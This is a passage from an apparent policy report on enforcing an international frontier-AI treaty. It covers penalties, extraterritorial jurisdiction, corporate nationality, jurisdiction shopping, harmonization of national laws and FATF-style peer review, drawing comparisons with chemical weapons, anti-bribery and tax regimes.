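Suppose the company with $50 billion in turnover believes that a forbidden run would raise its chance of dominating a trillion-dollar market by five percentage points. The expected gain is $50 billion. With a one-in-four chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed $200 billion to deter the run, which is four times the company's annual turnover. The company could not pay that, and a company that expects to go bankrupt if it loses the race may not care how large the fine is.

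This is a decisive objection to relying on fines to prevent the most dangerous training runs. Fines remain useful for duties where the gain from cheating is limited, such as reporting chips and incidents or protecting weights. For a forbidden run, the law has to remove the gain by stopping the run and destroying the weights. It also has to threaten executives with prison, since they care about their own freedom even if the company is willing to risk its existence.

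Daily penalties can help while a run is under way. The EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large technology platforms, allows penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover for each day a company defies certain orders. For this company, that is about $6.8 million a day, or $322 million over a 47-day run. That might persuade it to hand over documents, but it would not outweigh a $50 billion prize. The authority must therefore also be able to cut off the chips.

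### Penalties that nobody imposes

The chance of paying a fine depends on prosecutors and courts as well as inspectors. If the authority detects one in four forbidden runs but only half of those cases end in a fine, the chance of a fine falls to one in eight. The penalty needed to deter the $200 million run then doubles to $1.6 billion, above the EU's 3 percent maximum for the company in the table.

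A government may also prefer not to punish its leading AI company. Article 5 of the OECD anti-bribery convention forbids governments to let national economic interest, or the possible effect on relations with another state, influence bribery cases. In December 2006 Britain nevertheless ended an investigation into BAE Systems' arms sales to Saudi Arabia, after Saudi Arabia threatened to stop cooperating against terrorism. The government cited national security, which Article 5 does not mention, and Britain's highest court upheld the decision in 2008. Governments could easily make the same argument about frontier AI. A treaty should therefore require a government that drops a case on security grounds to explain its reasons to the treaty body and still stop the training run in question.

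The time limit for prosecution should start when the authority discovers the violation, because a hidden run may go undetected for years.

The EU can punish a state that fails to enforce its rules. In 2005 the Court of Justice ordered France to pay €20 million, plus nearly €58 million for every further six months of non-compliance, because it had tolerated the sale of undersized fish for years. Damjan and Lutman cite Advocate General Geelhoed's advice in that case that authorities must systematically follow up violations with proceedings that lead to effective penalties. Few states would let an AI treaty body fine them, so the parties would have to rely mainly on reviewing each other's enforcement. To make that possible, each national authority should publish the number of violations it found, the cases it dropped and the fines it collected.

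## Reaching companies and citizens abroad

Even a heavy penalty is useless against a company that no court can reach. A developer can incorporate in one country, manage its business from another and train its models in a third, and each government can then leave the training run for another to regulate. A treaty therefore has to specify which people and companies abroad each country's implementing statute covers, and how the other parties must help enforce it.

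### When a state may apply its law

Territory is the least disputed basis for jurisdiction. A state may regulate whatever happens within its borders, so Ireland can forbid a Canadian company from training a model in Dublin. Most states also claim jurisdiction over a crime if only part of it happened on their territory.

A state may also bind its nationals wherever they are, and it may act against conduct abroad that has substantial effects at home. Since 1945, American courts have applied competition law to foreign cartels because of their effects in the United States. Australia could likewise prosecute a foreign developer that used an AI agent to break into an Australian hospital's computers. A milder approach is to restrict market access, where the state sets conditions for selling to its residents but forbids nothing abroad.

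The United States goes further by applying its foreign direct product rules to some chipmaking equipment that other countries make with American technology, as Brookings notes. A treaty can't rely on this basis for jurisdiction, because few other states control a technology that everyone needs.

These grounds let a state apply its law to conduct abroad, but they don't let its police enforce that law there. In the *Lotus* case (1927), about a collision between a French and a Turkish ship, the Permanent Court of International Justice gave states wide freedom to apply their laws to events abroad, but held that a state may not exercise its power on another's territory without permission. France can make it a crime for a French citizen to order a forbidden training run in Brazil, but French officers can't enter the Brazilian data centre. They have to ask Brazil for help or wait for the suspect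 to come home.

European regulators have had trouble enforcing their decisions against Clearview AI, an American company that built a face-recognition database from online photographs. The French data protection authority fined it €20 million in 2022 and another €5.2 million in 2023 for ignoring the first decision. The Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview had no office in the EU and denied that EU law applied to it, and courts don't normally enforce another country's public fines.

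### The nationality clause in the Chemical Weapons Convention

Article VII(1)(c) of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each state to extend its penal law to acts abroad, but only those by "natural persons, possessing its nationality", according to the text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. The prohibition in subparagraph (a) covers companies, but only in places under the state's jurisdiction. A state must therefore be able to punish a chemist who is its national for making nerve agent abroad, but the Convention does not require it to be able to punish the company from the same country that employs her.

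This gap has probably done little harm to chemical disarmament, because almost every country is a party and the country where the factory stands normally has its own duty to prosecute. An AI treaty might start with far fewer members. A company from a member state could then hire local staff in a non-member state and train a forbidden model there, and the clause would not cover the company or those staff. The company's directors would be liable only if the home statute also punished people who order such a training run from abroad.

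Many states haven't adopted even the narrow clause. According to the OPCW, 132 of the 193 parties had reported adopting it in full by July 2025, and nine in part. The number reporting full adoption had risen by only ten since 2013.

A state can go beyond the Convention's text. Britain's *Chemical Weapons Act 1996* applies abroad to British nationals, Scottish partnerships and companies incorporated in the United Kingdom. Jersey, where many companies are registered, is a Crown dependency outside the United Kingdom, so the government had to extend the offence to Jersey companies separately, through the *Chemical Weapons Act 1996 (Jersey) Order 1998*. An AI statute should cover such territories from the start, because incorporating there is cheap and quick.

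### How anti-bribery law covers companies

Article 2 of the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention requires states to make companies liable for foreign bribery, and Article 4 requires jurisdiction whenever someone commits the offence "in whole or in part" on the state's territory. The OECD commentaries add that an extensive physical connection is not necessary. An AI statute could specify that approving the budget for a forbidden training run, sending the code or operating the chips remotely from the state's territory is enough to establish jurisdiction. A board could then not avoid its own country's law by renting chips abroad.

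Article 4 is weaker on nationality. A state must cover bribery committed by its nationals abroad only if it already prosecutes nationals for other crimes committed abroad, and it must then apply the same principles. The Convention doesn't define which companies count as nationals.

Britain's *Bribery Act 2010* fills much of this gap with a test of "close connection". According to the Act's official notes, the test covers British nationals, people ordinarily resident in the United Kingdom, and companies incorporated there. The residence test would cover an Indian engineer living in London, whom a clause limited to citizens would miss.

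Section 7 of the act also creates an offence of failing to prevent bribery. Temmink, a barrister, writes that it applies to any entity that carries on even part of a business in the United Kingdom, wherever the bribery takes place. The prosecutor doesn't have to prove that a director knew of the bribe, but the company can defend itself by proving that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. An AI statute could create a similar offence of failing to prevent a subsidiary, contractor or employee from carrying out an unapproved training run for the company's benefit. The statute should define selling a model online to residents as doing business in the country, because under British government guidance, merely having a British subsidiary doesn't make the parent subject to section 7.

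Leibold (2015) criticises broad jurisdiction, arguing that American prosecutors used the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act to collect large sums from foreign companies with little oversight and little thought for foreign policy. This criticism would be weaker between parties to an AI treaty, since they would have agreed in advance on what counts as an offence. It would still apply to companies from countries that had not joined.

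### Which country a company belongs to

A passport usually settles a citizen's nationality, but lawyers use at least three tests for a company's. The International Court of Justice used one of them, the place of incorporation, in *Barcelona Traction* (1970). It held that Belgium could not bring a claim for a power company with mostly Belgian shareholders, because the company was incorporated in Canada. The judgment was about which government may bring a claim for a company, so it doesn't stop states from using other tests in their own statutes.

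Suppose a developer is incorporated in country A, where it has only a postal address. The founder, a citizen of B, holds most of the votes and manages 300 researchers from an office in B. A subsidiary incorporated in C rents 20,000 chips there and starts a training run that nobody has approved.

| Test | Parent company | Subsidiary | Way round the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of incorporation | A | C | Register the company somewhere else |
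| Seat, where managers take the main decisions | B | Probably B, if it has no real managers of its own | Spread the managers over several countries |
| Control, through ownership or votes | B | B | Hide the owner behind nominees |

If A uses the seat test and B uses incorporation, neither state treats the parent company as its own, whereas both do if they swap tests. Overlapping claims cause legal disputes, but a gap may let the training run go ahead, so the treaty should require every state to cover any company that meets at least one of the three tests.

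Country C has the strongest claim because the chips are there, and it can have the operator switch them off. B can act against the founder, who is its citizen, and against the parent company, which has its seat there. If the orders came from the office in B, part of the offence also took place there. B can search that office and arrest the managers. A has authority over the parent company because it is incorporated there, but the subsidiary did the training, so A needs a law that makes it an offence to order the run or fail to prevent it. A could then freeze the parent's shares in the subsidiary or have a court wind the parent up. Any other country could prosecute researchers who are its citizens when they came home.

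If C had not joined the treaty, nobody else could lawfully enter the data centre without C's consent. B would become the most important country, since it could arrest the founder and forbid the researchers to continue. If B also stayed out, A could reach only the company's postal address and some shares. The parties could still limit the supply of chips. The MIRI draft presumes that they will refuse to sell AI chips to non-members, though it lets non-members rent monitored chips inside member states.

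### Research split between countries

Article VIII(4) of the MIRI draft forbids parties to "assist, encourage, or share" banned research. Its examples include funding, hosting, supervising, teaching and providing chips. Scher and colleagues wrote it for cases like that of the engineer in Germany, whose employer was in a second country and had its chips in a third. They want each state to be responsible for preventing any part of such work that happens under its jurisdiction, even if that part looks harmless by itself.

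Article VIII(4) doesn't quite achieve this, because it binds only "Parties", which are states. The preceding paragraph obliges them to prevent banned research by private entities but doesn't mention private help with it, so a cloud company could argue that it had merely rented out chips. Article VIII(4) also doesn't cover help with oversized training runs. A national statute should apply the list to people and companies, extend it to those runs, and punish only those who know what they are helping with, since it might otherwise cover a payroll clerk.

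American export controls already reach citizens and companies abroad. Since October 2022, "US persons" have needed a licence to support the development or production of advanced chips at certain Chinese factories, even if they supply nothing American. The term covers citizens, permanent residents, anyone in the United States, and companies organised under American law, including their foreign branches. Within a week of the announcement, ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, told its American employees to stop serving customers in China, without the United States having sent any inspectors to Chinese factories.

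But the rule doesn't treat a separately incorporated foreign subsidiary as a US person, and since 2023 it has exempted Americans who work for companies based in certain allied countries. A Chinese factory can also replace an American engineer with a Korean one. If every party to a treaty adopted the same rule, the factory would have to find an engineer from a country outside the treaty.

### Conditions for entering a market

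The EU AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever they are based. Most foreign developers must first appoint a representative in the EU, who keeps their technical documents and answers the AI Office's questions. The EU can restrict sales if a developer doesn't comply, so it has some power even over a company with no assets in Europe.

LaForge and Orr want middle powers to use their markets in the same way. According to PYMNTS, their list includes India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, calls pursuing such leverage unrealistic and recommends that safety advocates in these countries focus on how AI is used at home. He accepts that market rules formally govern entry and not development, but thinks developers can't feasibly build a wholly separate product for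 one market.

That last point gives market conditions some force. When a company tests its model so that it can sell it in Japan and Brazil, users in other countries benefit too. But rules about sales don't cover models that a developer keeps for internal use. Countries could close this gap by requiring a corporate group to declare all its frontier training runs before it may sell anything. Exporting countries would probably object to this requirement as a trade barrier, and it would still not deter a company that expected to gain more from a secret model than from sales in those markets.

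Market rules should depend on where customers are, not on their nationality. According to Brookings, when US export controls barred foreigners from two Anthropic models in June 2026, the company suspended both models for everyone because it could not verify nationality in real time.

### Contradictory orders

In 1965 the US government told the American company Fruehauf to stop its French subsidiary from delivering trailers bound for China. The subsidiary's French directors went to a French court, which appointed an administrator to carry out the contract. The US government claimed authority because an American company controlled the subsidiary, and the French court because the subsidiary was in France, so the company could not have obeyed both.

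One country might order a company to delete an AI model's weights while another orders it to keep them as evidence. In that case, the company should seal one copy under official supervision and delete the rest, and the authorities should destroy the sealed copy once the last case has ended. If one party orders a training run to stop and another wants it to continue, the order to stop should prevail until the treaty body's experts have reviewed it. No party should be able to punish a company for following these rules.

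Some countries have blocking statutes, which forbid companies to obey certain foreign laws or requests. A 1996 EU regulation forbids European companies to comply with the American sanctions it lists, now mainly on Cuba and Iran. China's 2021 Data Security Law forbids anyone to give data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval. Under that law, a Chinese cloud company could lawfully refuse to send Canada a Canadian developer's training logs. Parties to the treaty would have to exempt treaty requests from such laws.

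When several countries want to prosecute, the OECD convention requires them to consult but doesn't settle which one goes first if they disagree. A default rule would help. The country where the managers work could lead, because most suspects and records are there. If that country had not opened a case within 60 days, another could take over.

### Evidence and suspects in another country

Prosecutors obtain foreign evidence through mutual legal assistance, in which one government formally asks another to search premises, question witnesses or hand over records. In 2013 a review group appointed by President Obama found that the United States took about ten months on average to answer such requests. That is more than six times as long as the 47-day Canadian training run described earlier.

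Many countries also require dual criminality, which means that the conduct must be a crime in both countries. Suppose A prohibits unapproved runs above 10^25 FLOP, while B has failed to lower its threshold from 10^26. An unapproved run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP would be a crime only in A, and B could refuse to help. Article 9 of the OECD convention treats dual criminality as met if the offence falls within the convention. It also forbids states to refuse help in criminal matters because of bank secrecy. An AI treaty should likewise forbid states to refuse help because of trade secrecy, but keep the most sensitive files on site for inspectors to read.

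Germany, France and China generally don't extradite their own citizens outside special arrangements. Article 10 of the OECD convention requires a state that refuses to extradite someone solely because they are its citizen to submit the case to its own prosecutors.

### A minimum clause

The treaty should require each party to apply its offences to:

- conduct that takes place even partly on its territory, including approving, funding or remotely operating a forbidden run
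- its citizens and residents, wherever they act
- companies that are incorporated, managed or controlled there, including in its dependent territories
- companies doing business there that fail to prevent a forbidden run by someone acting for them
- anyone covered by these rules who knowingly helps with a forbidden run abroad

These rules need faster cooperation than ordinary criminal law provides. The 2001 Convention on Cybercrime already requires each party to have a contact point available at all hours. It also lets one state ask another to preserve computer data for at least 60 days while the requesting state prepares a full request. An AI treaty could require the preservation order within 24 hours and the evidence within 30 days. If the request shows good grounds to suspect a forbidden run, the country hosting the chips should also have to pause the run within 24 hours, without waiting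 for a court to decide who is guilty.

A government might withdraw from the treaty to protect a company under investigation. Under Article 17 of the OECD convention, withdrawal takes effect after a year, and the state must still deal with requests for assistance or extradition that it received before then. An AI treaty should also require the state to preserve the logs and any seized weights until those cases end.

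## Differences between national laws and how companies could exploit them

A treaty can require its parties to apply their laws to companies abroad, but each country will do so under its own statute, and some statutes will cost less to comply with than others. A developer planning a training run could compare these costs much as it compares electricity prices. Placing a company, a training run or a release in the country where compliance costs least is called jurisdiction shopping.

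Negotiators can limit the differences in two ways. Under minimum harmonization, the treaty sets a floor that every national law must meet and may exceed. Under maximum harmonization, national laws may be neither weaker nor stricter than the common rule. The EU uses both. Its directive on environmental crime sets minimum rules, so member states can punish polluters more severely. Its 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices also rules out stricter national laws. In 2009 the Court of Justice held that Belgium could not keep a general ban on offers that tie one product to another, even though the ban protected consumers more than the directive did.

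### Where laws must match and where a floor is enough

A treaty can choose between the two methods item by item.

| Item | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Units and counting rules for FLOP and chip-hours | Identical | Two authorities must get the same total for the same run |
| Definitions of developer, training run and incident | Identical | An activity can fall between two definitions |
| Reporting forms, deadlines and run numbers | Identical | Companies file once, and the treaty body can add up the reports |
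| Secrecy rules for inspections | Identical | Too little secrecy exposes developers, and too much blocks inspectors |
| Compute threshold | Floor | A country that covers smaller models harms no other party |
| Safety tests, audits and security | Floor | Nobody yet knows which duties work best |
| Whistleblower protection | Floor | Stronger protection in one country helps the others |
| Fines and prison terms | Floor | A company that obeys the law never pays them |

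Some differences between national laws create more work than others for a company that operates in many countries. If 30 countries set different standards for protecting model weights, a developer can meet all of them by building its security to the strictest one. But if each country has its own incident form, the developer has to fill in all 30. Assuming 15 hours per form, one incident would take 450 hours of paperwork, compared with 15 for a single shared form.

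National laws need to use the same definitions, because companies can exploit differences even between equally strict ones. Suppose country A's law covers the company that starts a training run, and country B's covers the company that finishes it. If a company in B started a run and sold the half-trained model to a company in A, which finished it, neither law would apply. A minimum standard would not prevent this, since neither definition is clearly weaker than the other.

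The case for a floor on safety duties is that governments are still learning. CSIS describes the American states as test beds. In July 2025, California's legislature added a duty to hire an outside evaluator to SB 53, then removed it before the final text. New York dropped a similar duty from its bill, and Illinois then enacted one. Illinois could not have tried this if the three laws had to be identical. *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Governor Newsom proposed going further, with an emergency power to shut AI down, baseline safety standards, mandatory third-party oversight and a cap on recursive self-improvement (AI systems improving their own successors).

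If the treaty sets only minimum standards, companies can't predict how much stricter each country's rules will be. A government might even write a strict rule to keep out foreign competitors. The treaty should therefore require governments to apply any stricter rules equally to domestic and foreign developers, and to give companies a few months' notice of them.

### The American states and federal preemption

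The United States is having the same argument about its state laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The GW Regulatory Studies Center considers the three laws together a coherent compliance regime because they share scope, definitions and core duties. New York and Illinois largely copied California without a treaty requiring it, and companies encouraged them to. On the day the Illinois House passed its bill, OpenAI published a governance framework designed to fit all three laws, according to Crowell & Moring.

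The remaining differences are mostly in the duties the laws impose. New York's act has no whistleblower provisions, for instance, and only Illinois requires audits. A large developer can comply with all three laws by meeting the strictest version of each duty. Moving its headquarters to Texas would not exempt it, since Crowell & Moring note that the laws cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in the three states.

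A treaty should name a single start date for every party, because lawyers can differ about start dates even within one state. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* gives January 2028 as the start of incident reporting in Illinois, a year after the date Morrison Foerster gives for the act taking effect.

Opponents of state laws want Congress to preempt them, which means replacing them with a federal rule that states may not exceed. *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* argues that a patchwork of state and local proposals threatens innovation, and points out that Congress has preempted local rules in aviation, railroads, and food and drug safety. It also cites Colorado's governor, who asked Congress to override his own state's AI law. The number of state bills supports the complaint about a patchwork. Mondaq's *Congress And State Lawmakers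 Are Racing To Keep Up With AI* (2026) counts more than 1,500 AI bills in state legislatures this year, though few of them concern frontier models.

Thierer's precedents, aviation and drugs, also weaken his case. Both have federal agencies that license products and can ground an aircraft or withdraw a medicine. Congress has not created a comparable regime for frontier AI, so preempting the state laws before it does would leave a gap. The draft Great American AI Act of June 2026 would build on the states' approach and preempt certain state laws on AI development for three years. If the federal duties were weaker than the state ones, the United States would have a single compliance system but less protection.

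As a compromise, states can accept equivalent federal rules in place of some of their own. All three laws do this, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). Parties to a treaty could accept each other's safety tests and audits in the same way. The treaty wouldn't need to settle the American dispute, because it would bind the United States to minimum national standards and Congress could still decide whether California may set stricter ones.

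### When a company moves

A company that cares only about cost will move when it saves more than the move costs:

compliance cost at home − compliance cost in the host country > cost of moving

In this illustrative example, meeting the treaty's minimum requirements costs a developer $70 million over five years. Stricter duties in its home country raise the total to $120 million.

| Situation | Home | Host | Saving | Cost of moving | Decision |
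|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host law meets the floor | 120 | 70 | 50 | 60 | Stays |
| Host law has a gap | 120 | 30 | 90 | 60 | Moves and gains 30 |
| Host law meets the floor, and only the training run moves | 120 | 70 | 50 | 15 | Moves the run and gains 35 |

If moving costs 60, the home country can raise its own compliance cost to 130 before the developer has a reason to leave. If the developer can rent chips abroad and move only the training run for 15, the limit falls to 85. So a floor leaves a country less room to be strict when moving is easy. The country regains some of that room if its law still applies to a company that trains abroad, because the developer would then have to relocate its managers, owners and registered office as well to escape it.

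Whether a developer moves also depends on how long it plans to stay abroad. Over ten years, it saves 100 at the floor but pays the 60 only once, so it moves. But the host country might tighten its law after two years, in which case the developer would have paid to move for very little benefit.

Faster approval may be worth more to a developer than avoiding all the paperwork. At the chip rent used earlier, getting approval 30 days sooner could save a developer with 50,000 chips up to $72 million, more than the moving cost in the table. If the host country has not prohibited a dangerous run, the developer gains whatever the run is worth. For the $200 million run used earlier to illustrate fines, that gain would far exceed any realistic difference in filing costs.

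### Five kinds of gap

| Gap | Example | How a company could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 27 parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention had reported no implementing law by July 2025 | Do in that country what others forbid |
| Narrower definition | New York dropped its clause on distilled models | Design the model to fall just outside |
| Exemption | The US president may refuse a chemical weapons inspection | Work in an exempt facility or for an exempt customer |
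| Weak enforcement | Six EU countries still had no AI authority in November 2026 | Ignore the law and accept the small risk |
| Late enactment | The United States declared its chemical plants three years late | Finish the work before the law starts |

A narrower definition in a national law is harder to spot than an omission, which anyone who reads the statute can find. A company may also be able to exploit the narrower definition without moving, by changing its model so that the law no longer covers it.

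A country whose law meets the floor can still undercut the others by enforcing it weakly. Suppose the host's law costs a developer 70 to obey, but a developer that ignores it has only a 10 percent chance of paying a fine of 300. Ignoring the law then costs it 30 on average, the same as in the second row of the relocation table. The other parties couldn't detect this from the text of the law, so they would have to look at the regulator's staff and cases.

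Companies could exploit even a temporary gap between national laws because AI training is fast. If one country enacts its statute a year after the others, a company could complete seven consecutive 47-day training runs there in the meantime. The finished models would still exist once the law took effect, so the statute must also cover possessing and using models trained during the delay.

### The American exceptions to the Chemical Weapons Convention

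The United States helped write the Chemical Weapons Convention and then exempted itself from parts of it. The implementing act of October 1998 contains three exceptions:

- The president may deny a request to inspect any facility if the inspection may threaten national security.
- Nobody may send samples from an inspection to a laboratory outside the United States.
- Companies need not report mixtures that contain less than 10 percent of a Schedule 2 chemical or 80 percent of a Schedule 3 chemical, or certain by-products in waste. Schedule 3 includes phosgene, a poison gas from the First World War.

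The Convention has no provision for refusing an inspection, so using the first exception would probably violate the Convention. The ban on exporting samples matters less often, because inspectors bring their own equipment. But when results are in doubt, testing at an outside laboratory may be the only way to settle whether a country has cheated. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, the third exception was meant to spare paper manufacturers and similar companies, but critics thought the wording far too broad.

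The exceptions were concessions made to get the United States to join the Convention. The Senate approved it by 74 votes to 26, five days before it took effect, and made the ban on exporting samples a condition. Tucker's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2001) says the Clinton administration accepted the legislation as part of a deal with Senate leaders. A defender could reasonably argue that a treaty with the United States and three exceptions was better than one without the United States. But the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the chemical industry, which had the most secrets to lose, hadn't asked for the exceptions. *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban*, published in Issues in Science and Technology in early 1998, points out that all three had agreed to the original inspection rules.

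That article predicted that other countries would "surely exploit these loopholes". By 2001, Tucker reported that some governments, such as India and Russia, had "initiated steps to duplicate them". India's law confirms part of this. Section 4 of the Parliament of India's *The Chemical Weapons Convention Act, 2000* (2000), passed less than two years after the American act, lets the government deny an inspection it considers contrary to India's national security or economic interests. This power covers only chemical weapons production facilities, whereas the American one covers any facility. But "economic interests" is a much looser ground, and a government could invoke it to protect a favoured company. Tucker mentions only first steps by Russia, which don't show that it passed a similar law.

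So at least one country adopted a version of the most damaging exception, and the timing suggests that it had the American example in mind. Critics had feared that many countries would do so. No country is known to have requested a challenge inspection, so the powers to refuse one remain untested. Those powers may still have done harm, because a government that reserves the right to refuse inspections is badly placed to demand them elsewhere. Tucker suggests that the United States, which accused Iran of keeping chemical weapons, may have avoided requesting an inspection there partly because it feared a retaliatory one at home.

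The United States did not declare its chemical industry until May 2000, so its companies avoided routine inspections for three years while European companies received most of them. In 1999 the European states refused further inspections until the United States complied. Iran and other states that were late with their own declarations could cite the American delay.

An AI statute could easily contain similar exceptions. It might let a president refuse inspectors entry to any data centre that serves the military, and some of the largest cloud companies have military customers. A ban on sending "model data" abroad could stop even a 32-byte fingerprint from reaching the treaty body. Both exceptions would sound reasonable to legislators, but each would prevent a large part of verification.

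### How often companies shop for a jurisdiction

Shipping shows how widely companies will shop for favorable laws when switching countries costs them almost nothing. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands register around 45 percent of the world's merchant fleet by carrying capacity, mostly for owners based elsewhere. The owners get low taxes and the freedom to hire foreign crews. They can register ships in Liberia or the Marshall Islands without going there, since private companies in Virginia run both registers. A 1986 UN convention would have required a real economic link between a ship and the country where it is registered, but it never took effect because too few states ratified it.

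The EU requires ships flying its members' flags to be scrapped at approved yards. Some owners avoid this by selling an old ship to a dealer, who registers it in a country such as Comoros for its last voyage, to be scrapped on a South Asian beach. A developer might similarly place a single training run under another country's law.

However, shipping safety did not collapse, because port states stopped relying on flag states to enforce it. Since 1982, a group of maritime authorities, at first all European, has coordinated inspections of foreign ships in its members' ports, where dangerous ships can be detained. The group also ranks flags by their record, and Liberia and the Marshall Islands have spent years on its white list of flags with good records. Both registers had a commercial reason to improve, since shipowners lose money when inspectors detain their ships.

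Data protection in Ireland is harder to interpret. Under the EU's data protection law, in force since 2018, the regulator in the country where a company has its main European establishment leads cross-border cases. For Meta, Google, Apple and TikTok, that is usually Ireland. Other regulators complained for years that the Irish regulator was slow and lenient. It proposed a fine of €30 million to €50 million for WhatsApp in 2021, and raised it to €225 million after the other regulators overruled it. In 2023 it proposed no fine for Meta's transfers of data to the United States, but the others insisted on one, which came to €1.2 billion.

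This is good evidence that one regulator can become a weak point for a whole continent, but it does little to show that companies chose Ireland for that reason. Google opened its Dublin office in 2003 and Facebook followed in 2008, long before the law existed, and low corporate tax and an English-speaking workforce are enough to explain the choice. By 2025 Ireland had also imposed more in data protection fines than any other EU country, partly because other EU regulators could overrule its own. Facebook did respond to the law by changing its terms shortly before the law took effect. The change gave about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America a contract with its American company instead of its Irish one, without moving any office or server.

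Economists have long tested whether strict environmental laws drive industry abroad, and their studies of factories find much less shopping for lenient laws. *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* (Dechezleprêtre and Sato, 2017) reviews this research and finds small effects on trade, jobs and plant location, concentrated in a few energy-intensive industries. Regulation was usually a minor cost compared with wages, transport and access to customers. Some studies do find that companies shift abroad. For example, *US Environmental Regulation and FDI* (Hanna, 2010) estimates that American multinationals covered by stricter air-pollution rules increased their foreign assets by about 5 percent.

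*Footloose and Pollution-Free* (Ederington, Levinson and Minier, 2005) helps reconcile the two findings. The industries with the highest pollution costs tended to be the hardest to move, so averages across all industries understated the effect on mobile ones.

Compliance costs of $120 million over five years would be about 0.05 percent of turnover for a frontier AI company that earns $50 billion a year, too little to make it abandon its researchers and customers. Large data centres are also hard to move, and spare capacity is scarce. But a developer can send its code to rented chips abroad in an afternoon. Most companies probably wouldn't relocate to avoid ordinary duties. They would mainly seek out more lenient laws when one country forbids or delays a valuable training run and another doesn't, and these are the cases of most concern for a treaty.

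### Rules that close the gaps between parties

*Bans on reservations.* A reservation is a statement by which a state, on joining a treaty, excludes or changes the effect of a provision. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids reservations to its articles, but this did not stop the United States from reaching a similar result through its own statute. An AI treaty should therefore also prohibit exemptions in national law except those on a closed list. For example, the list could let a country shield a military project's code from view, but never refuse entry or withhold chip counts. This prohibition would be difficult in Washington, because the Senate said in its 1997 resolution that American negotiators should not agree to treaties that bar reservations. Negotiators may have to include narrow exceptions in the treaty to keep senators from writing broad ones later.

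National AI laws could include an anti-avoidance clause like the one in EU tax law, which requires authorities to ignore an arrangement that is not genuine and has tax avoidance as one of its main purposes. The clause could apply home rules to a training run that a developer moved abroad just before a stricter law took effect. Purpose would be hard to prove, because a developer that moved to Norway could say, perhaps truthfully, that it wanted cheap hydropower. The law could presume avoidance if the run moved within six months of a new rule while the research team stayed at home, and let the company rebut the presumption. Such a clause suits filing duties and fines, but it is too vague to justify a prison sentence.

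*Top-up rules.* More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum tax of 15 percent for corporate groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million. If a subsidiary pays only 9 percent in one country, the parent's country can collect the other 6. If the parent's country doesn't, other countries where the group operates can. The low-tax country may also collect the difference first, as Ireland, whose standard rate is 12.5 percent, has done since 2024. A country that taxes these groups below the minimum no longer attracts them with its low rate, and the difference goes to other countries.

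A top-up rule for AI would apply to duties instead of money. Suppose a host country's law omits the model evaluations and audits that the treaty requires, which would save a developer 40. The developer's home authority would require them for any covered training run the group carries out abroad. Moving would then cost 130 (30 under the host country's law, 40 for the top-up and 60 for the move itself), compared with 120 for staying at home, so the developer stays. If it moves only the run, at a cost of 15, it still saves 35, but it has to meet the treaty's floor wherever it trains. The home authority should require no more than the floor, because the treaty deliberately leaves countries free to differ above it.

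The comparison with tax has limits. A government can collect unpaid tax years later, but an evaluation is of little use once a dangerous model has escaped, so the top-up would have to apply before the training run starts. The home authority can demand test results and records from the parent company, but inspecting the data centre depends on the host country and the treaty body. If a developer has no parent abroad, no other home authority could apply the top-up, and the duty would fall to the countries where the developer sells its model. The top-up also requires a review, accepted by both governments, to decide whether the host's law falls short.

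The tax agreement also shows that a powerful state can win its companies an exemption from such a rule. The Trump administration rejected the agreement in January 2025. A year later, the participating countries exempted groups based in the United States from other countries' top-up taxes on their foreign profits, but not from domestic minimum taxes in the countries where they operate.

### Companies in countries outside the treaty

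None of these remedies, including a ban on reservations, can bind a country that hasn't joined the treaty. In the relocation model, a developer that moves to a country with no law saves 120 and pays 60 to move, for a net gain of 60. The parties can remove that gain by combining chip export bans, conditions on market access and prosecutions of their own citizens. Together these would have to cost the developer more than 60, which is plausible if it earns most of its revenue in member countries.

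The Chemical Weapons Convention used trade restrictions to encourage states to join. It forbids members to transfer the most dangerous listed chemicals to non-members, and since April 2000 it has also forbidden transfers of a second group. The convention had 143 members by early 2001, though the trade rules were only one of several reasons to join. North Korea has never joined, and Syria joined only in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus and under threat of American air strikes.

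Trade pressure works on a country that wants to attract foreign developers, but it has little effect on one with its own developer, chips and customers, where nobody needs to relocate. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers an agreement between NATO's members and China under which a lagging outsider acquires enough chips to catch up. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, and Finke recommends letting a party withdraw on four months' notice so that it can stay ahead of the outsider. One successful outsider could therefore lead the parties to leave. If the outsider were the United States or China, harmonizing everyone else's laws would mainly determine where the smaller developers trained.

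## Checking the quality of national laws by peer review

Countries can close the gaps between their laws only if somebody notices them, and some gaps don't appear in the statutes. In several other fields, states let officials from other countries examine their laws and regulators, a practice called peer review.

### How a review runs

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, has one of the most elaborate peer review systems. The country under review first answers a questionnaire. A team of mostly officials from other countries then compares that country's laws with FATF's 40 Recommendations and grades it on each one. According to FinIntegrity, "compliant" means no shortcomings, "largely compliant" means minor ones, "partially compliant" means moderate ones, and "non-compliant" means major ones.

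These grades cover only whether the right rules and institutions exist. To find out whether they work, the team visits the country and interviews regulators, prosecutors and banks. It then rates effectiveness from low to high on 11 outcomes, such as whether the country prosecutes money launderers. Under the procedures in FATF (2022), the country must prove both that it has the right rules and institutions and that they work. A regulator that can't show any cases can therefore get a poor rating even if the reviewers can't prove that it ignored any.

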